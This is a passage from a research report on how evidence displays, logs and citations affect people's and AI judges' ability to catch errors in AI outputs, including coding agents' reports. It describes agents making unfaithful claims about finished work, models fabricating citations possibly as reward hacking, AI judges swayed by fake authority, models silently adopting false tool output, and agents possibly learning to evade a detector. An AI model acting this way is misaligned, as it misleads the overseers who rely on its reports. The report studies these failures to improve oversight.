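A log can support a false claim if the test for cancelled orders expects the wrong amount. A participant would have to look beyond the log to find the error.

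The participants should be working programmers who can run the code, because their ability to run it is the main reason to expect a weaker effect. They would need to decide whether refunds work, not just whether a test passed. Gao draws this distinction between the outcome of a check and the wider adequacy of the program. Paying participants for correct decisions would mean that mistakes cost them money.

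The researchers would record whether participants accepted the claim, whether they opened the log and how long they took. They would also ask anyone who rejected a claim to identify the fault, since a person can reject a false claim for a bad reason. Confidence ratings would be worth adding because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a larger difference in confidence than in accuracy.

The most important comparison is between false claims that cite an insufficient log and false claims that cite no log. If people reject fewer of the former, log citations have made them worse at catching errors. Recording who opened the log would help explain why. If rejections fell even among people who never opened it, that would suggest that the mere presence of a citation persuaded them. If rejections fell only among people who opened it, that would suggest that they misread it. Comparing these two groups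 would provide weaker evidence, because participants would choose whether to open the log. People might instead reject more false claims when a log is cited, as participants did when Kim and colleagues gave them accurate sources.

Suppose people reject 50 per cent of false claims without a log and 40 per cent with an insufficient one. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. These standards correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve, and the number of judgements needed in each group is approximately

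n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives a requirement of about 390 independent judgements of false claims per group. Detecting a fall of only 5 points would take about 1,560 per group. The Python experiment had 71 judgements of silent defects in total.

Each group could have fewer than 390 people if each person judged several claims, but then the judgements would not be independent. If each person judged five false claims, and two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the correction used earlier for repeated ratings would multiply the number of judgements needed by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Each group would then need about 860 judgements from 172 people, or 688 programmers across all four groups.

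The share of false claims is also hard to set. If half the reports were false, participants would soon become suspicious, and log citations might look less harmful than they are in ordinary use. If one report in five were false, each group would need about 1,950 judgements to include 390 of false claims, even before correcting for repeated judgements. A compromise would be to show each person many true reports that are quick to judge, with a false one late in the sequence, after the agent has built up a good record.

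The researchers could test whether people mistake a log's authenticity for evidence that the claim is true by adding a seal to half of the logs, with a note that the system recorded them and nobody has altered them. All the logs would be genuine. If people accepted more false claims when the insufficient or irrelevant logs had a seal, the seal would be giving them confidence that the logs did not justify.

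## What makes readers check the evidence, and can software check it for them?

Developers should judge a way of showing evidence by how many errors it helps users catch, because users' opinions of it can be a poor guide. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants rated AI-written explanations 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.1 for full articles, yet they caught far fewer errors with the explanations.

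### Articles, passages and explanations

Irons and colleagues showed 162 US adults 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. Participants checked the answers against the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation written by a language model.

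Two published averages, overall accuracy and the share of answers accepted, are enough to work out how many errors each group caught. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers they rejected. Then

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

and subtracting one from the other gives

w = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

With explanations, accuracy was 80.8 per cent and acceptance 86.5 per cent, so people rejected about 41 per cent of the wrong answers.

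| What participants saw | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 41% |

Explanations cut both the time and the share of errors caught by almost half. Overall accuracy obscures the drop in errors caught because most of the answers were right, so people who accept nearly everything still score well. Accuracy fell only from 85.7 per cent with the full article to 80.8 per cent with explanations, and the differences between groups were not significant.

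The passages look like a good compromise. People worked faster with them than with the full article and rejected at least as many wrong answers. But they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain what they needed. For answers that summarised or listed several points, accuracy was somewhat lower with passages, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

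The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes produced objections instead. The researchers also excluded data from people who rarely opened the evidence, so the results apply to readers who look at it.

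### Evidence without the checker's verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated the evidence that an AI fact-checker finds from its opinion of that evidence. The system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups of human raters, averaging about 72 people each, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the system's output.

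The main results cover 280 sentences on which the system had low confidence and its verdicts were right only 60.5 per cent of the time. When its verdict was right, the evidence helped: raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, the evidence did no detectable harm, as the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

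Adding the system's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 per cent when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Search results without the selected quotations had no detectable effect in either case, so selecting the quotations seems to have mattered.

These figures don't show that people recognize bad evidence. Raters in the evidence-only group never saw the verdict, and the quotations may have been good even when the system drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this. The sentences were also a mix of true and false, so the results show how often the assistant misled raters but not how many false sentences they caught.

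The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence alone no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made raters less accurate than giving them no help. A display that helps new users of a coding agent might likewise do little for experienced users, or hinder them.

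### Evidence one click away

People open evidence much more often when it is already on the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false, with a certainty score, and was wrong on half of them. Participants could click to read two evidence documents listed beside the verdict. They could then use the AI's verdict or say that they would do more research.

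Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where sources were links to other websites, people opened at least one in about a quarter of cases. The first group probably checked more because the documents were closer to hand and because they had to evaluate the AI system, with up to five minutes for each claim.

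Explanations made participants less likely to open every document. When they saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83 per cent did so. That fell to 57 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the verdict, and to 55 per cent when they saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty.

| What came with the verdict | Opened every document | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
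| Certainty score only | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences in the last column were not significant. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That may be true, but a rough interval for the effect of explaining the verdict runs from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise in the use of wrong verdicts. That range includes the rises of about 5 and 9 points that Kim and colleagues found from explanations, so this experiment doesn't rule them out.

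All participants had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Choosing to do more research is also easier than finding an error, and participants chose it for about a quarter of the correct verdicts too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants then took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Marks that show where to look

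Marking a doubtful figure gives readers a reason to check it. In the second experiment of *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people used an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. On the last of three choices, the tool tended to give a wrong figure in response to the first query.

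Only 26 per cent of people chose correctly when the figures were in plain text, compared with 53 per cent when the tool marked low-confidence figures in red and 58 per cent when it also marked high-confidence figures in green. The marks worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for a full comparison, 15 of 31 followed up usefully when they saw marks, compared with 2 of 19 when they didn't.

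This is the largest improvement in error detection in any of these studies, but the researchers had arranged for the marks to be right. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last task, so its errors usually came with low confidence. The model was GPT-3, already old by then. A real system will sometimes be confident and wrong. A green mark on a wrong figure might do harm, as the green check marks may have done in the agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but this experiment had little chance to detect such harm.

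### Less trust, but no more editing

A display can also make people warier without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail, an interface that splits an AI answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in research papers. It marks unsupported claims and points out relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that opened the source passage.

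Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, a significant difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Reliance did not change detectably. The researchers measured it as the share of the original wording that survived editing:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / length of the longer text)

It was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. The researchers suggest that time pressure and the effort of learning it may have kept people from acting on their doubts.

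The reliance score is a poor measure of whether people correct errors. If a text has 150 scored words and an editor corrects one false number, reliance is still above 0.99. Someone who rewrites half the text for style but leaves the false number would score about 0.5. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count the errors that participants fixed, so people may have caught more errors with PaperTrail, or fewer. The study had 26 participants, so it could also have missed a modest change in editing.

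### How much would an automatic checker miss?

Most of these designs still leave the reader to compare each claim with its evidence. Software could make some of these comparisons. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads an agent's report and the records that preceded it. It picks out claims that can be checked, compares them with the records, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button.

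On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it flagged 87 per cent of the claims that human annotators had found unfaithful (its recall), and 91 per cent of its flags were right (its precision). The researchers compared it with the same model given only the report, the records and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| For every 100 unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
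| Caught | 87 | 60 |
| Missed | 13 | 40 |
| False alarms | 9 | 16 |

A reader who trusted FaithDetector completely would therefore accept 13 of every 100 unfaithful claims, though a few of those might be true.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error would do. About one in five claims in this collection was unfaithful, compared with about one in thirty of those FaithDetector left unflagged. If a check takes 3 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, as in the earlier example, checking a claim that the software hasn't screened is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 19 minutes. For an unflagged claim, the threshold rises to almost two hours. A reader could reasonably skip checking most unflagged claims about a small script, but not one saying that a security fix is live.

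FaithDetector could make readers careless and still reduce the number of unfaithful claims they miss. Suppose a reader catches half of all unfaithful claims unaided. If she uses FaithDetector and stops checking for herself, she misses 13 in 100 unfaithful claims instead of 50. If she keeps checking as carefully as before, and the claims FaithDetector misses are no harder for her to catch than the rest, she misses 6 or 7.

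These figures may be optimistic. Yang and colleagues left out claims that could not be settled from the records, and they warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They tested the detector on sessions from public projects and say that it should support review rather than replace it. They did not test how people use its flags. Training agents to satisfy such a detector could also teach them to evade it. Still, it did much better than the AI adjudicator that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried, although they tested theirs on a harder selection of claims.

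Software can also select which claims a person should see. Jain and colleagues accepted their automated fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and sent the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people who saw its evidence. Accuracy across all the sentences rose from 87.7 per cent for the fact-checker alone to 91.3 per cent. The higher figure relies on a majority vote of several raters per sentence. One rater per sentence would have given about 90 per cent, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

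This approach doesn't catch the fact-checker's confident mistakes. The fact-checker alone got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people reviewed, so about 125 errors went unreviewed.

### AI judges and fake references

An automatic checker is no use if citations sway its judgements as easily as they sway people's. Researchers have studied this mostly with AI judges, which are language models that choose between answers or score them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues from earlier that year in which fabricated citations made AI judges less accurate. Ye, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, built a test of the same weakness in which a language model invents a plausible book reference for the worse of two answers.

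Even then, the evidence was mixed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that when references were added to answers, GPT-4o-mini often called them "unnecessary" and lowered the score. But those references were real and were added to make the answers more credible, so the paper did not test invented sources for wrong answers.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. They added invented studies, scholarly jargon and the names of institutions to the wrong answer and left the right answer plain. The judge had to pick the right one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

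| Judge | Fake authority on the wrong answer | The same, after a warning | Confident wording on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

The researchers did not test the judges on the same pairs without the fake authority, so the first column alone can't show how much the fake authority misled them. The judges did far better in a separate test, shown in the last column, which drew on the same set of questions but made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant. Ignorance of the facts therefore probably doesn't explain most of their errors in the first column, but the jargon may have contributed as much as the invented studies.

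Warning the judge models about fake authority before they decided helped all three. Asking them to look for bias afterwards helped less. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 62 of its 106 errors with the warning, but 28 when asked to look for bias afterwards. In a typical failure, the model labelled the citation fabricated and the claim false, but still called its original choice unbiased.

Citations don't always make models more likely to accept a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors in three models by about 7 to 14 percentage points, as if the models had treated them as a warning sign. They increased errors slightly in three others and made no significant difference in the seventh.

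Invented citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. Another language model judged errors with only a yes-or-no label, so the results don't show whether a model rejected a true claim or accepted it and repeated the invented source.

AI judges often can't open the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that four AI judges favoured answers with more diverse citations more strongly than people did, even though none could open the cited pages. A higher number of citations did not consistently help an answer. A judge's explanation may not reveal such influences. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving an answer's supposed date or author shifted the verdicts of two models, but their explanations never mentioned the labels.

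If developers use such judges in training, the judges could reward the wrong behaviour. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hypothesizes that models learn to fabricate citations because a claim with a fake citation looks as well supported as one with a real citation to an evaluator that doesn't check. Search Arena's votes raise the same concern about human evaluators.

### Do models defer to tool results?

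A program that checks an agent's report has to read logs, which usually arrive as tool results. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested in August whether this format makes a false claim more convincing. The conversation contained a single colour code, which was wrong, and Claude Opus 5 had to name the code assigned to an item or abstain if it had no good basis for an answer.

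| Where the wrong code appeared | Times the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| Earlier statement by the assistant, first run | 0 of 22 |
| Tool result, first run | 14 of 24 |
| Earlier statement by the assistant, second run | 0 of 24 |
| Tool result, second run | 7 of 24 |
| Announced plain text, third experiment | 60 of 60 |
| Announced tool result, third experiment | 57 of 60 |

The first two runs suggest that tool results carry special authority. But in the third experiment, the user announced both a tool result and a plain-text record in advance and told the model to inspect them. The model then adopted the wrong code from plain text every time. Presenting something as a record to consult may therefore matter more than its format. However, the model adopted the wrong code close to 100 per cent of the time with both formats, so the third experiment could hardly have detected an advantage for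 tool results.

Labelling the record as "unchecked" did not help. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials when the tool result included a field with that label. Giving the model a way to check the code did help. In a separate run, Bronder provided a tool that returned the correct code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a wrong code, though other details of that run also differed.

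Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used a wider range of tasks. They altered what tools returned to 14 models and counted how often the false content reached the final answer. The average rate was 68.0 per cent for web searches, 40.1 per cent for summaries by another AI agent, and 35.5 per cent for the output of an arithmetic program. Even on arithmetic they got right without a tool, the models adopted the false result a third of the time.

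Six of the models also received the same false content as information from the user.

| False content | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Summaries by another agent | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Program output | 40.2% | 1.8% |

Program output is the closest of the three to a terminal log, and it was the only one for which the tool made a large difference. The format may not be the only reason, because the models' access to tools and the structure of the conversation also differed between the two conditions. The models' reasoning often mentioned the problem when their answers to the user did not. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in about nine in ten of the runs where they adopted false program output. But across search and program tasks, only 4.2 per cent of the answers in which any model adopted false output included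 a warning.

Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced how often they adopted false program output from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy when the output was correct. The gain was modest, and a checker that can only read the old log could not make the extra calls.

These experiments concern false logs, but the logs in the agent cases described earlier were genuine. A checker that accepts every line of a genuine log can still be useful if it detects that a line names an older commit. FaithDetector's score is better evidence of that ability than any test with altered tool results.

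### Agents' reports and question answering

Only two of these measures have direct evidence from agents' work. FaithDetector finds most unfaithful claims in real coding reports, but nobody has tested whether its flags lead people to reject more of those claims. The evidence for the other measure, the checklist tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, is weak.

The evidence on the other displays comes from checking facts, extracting answers from articles, editing research summaries and choosing cars. Researchers have tried the warnings to AI judges only on factual questions. None of these tasks involved an agent's claim that it had finished something.

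Evidence without a verdict seems the easiest of these ideas to adapt. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues saw the sentence they were judging but not the fact-checker's opinion of it. For a coding agent, a second program could find the log lines relevant to each claim and leave the decision to the reader. For the claim that production was "deployed and healthy", it could put the commit in the health check next to the commit that contained the fix. The reader could then compare the two strings without having to know where to find them.

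Red marks would be just as easy to add, since FaithDetector already identifies doubtful claims. But 13 in 100 unfaithful claims would then be unmarked, and readers might take the missing mark to mean someone had checked them. Spatharioti and colleagues arranged for most errors to be marked, so their result can't show how often people would catch the unmarked ones.
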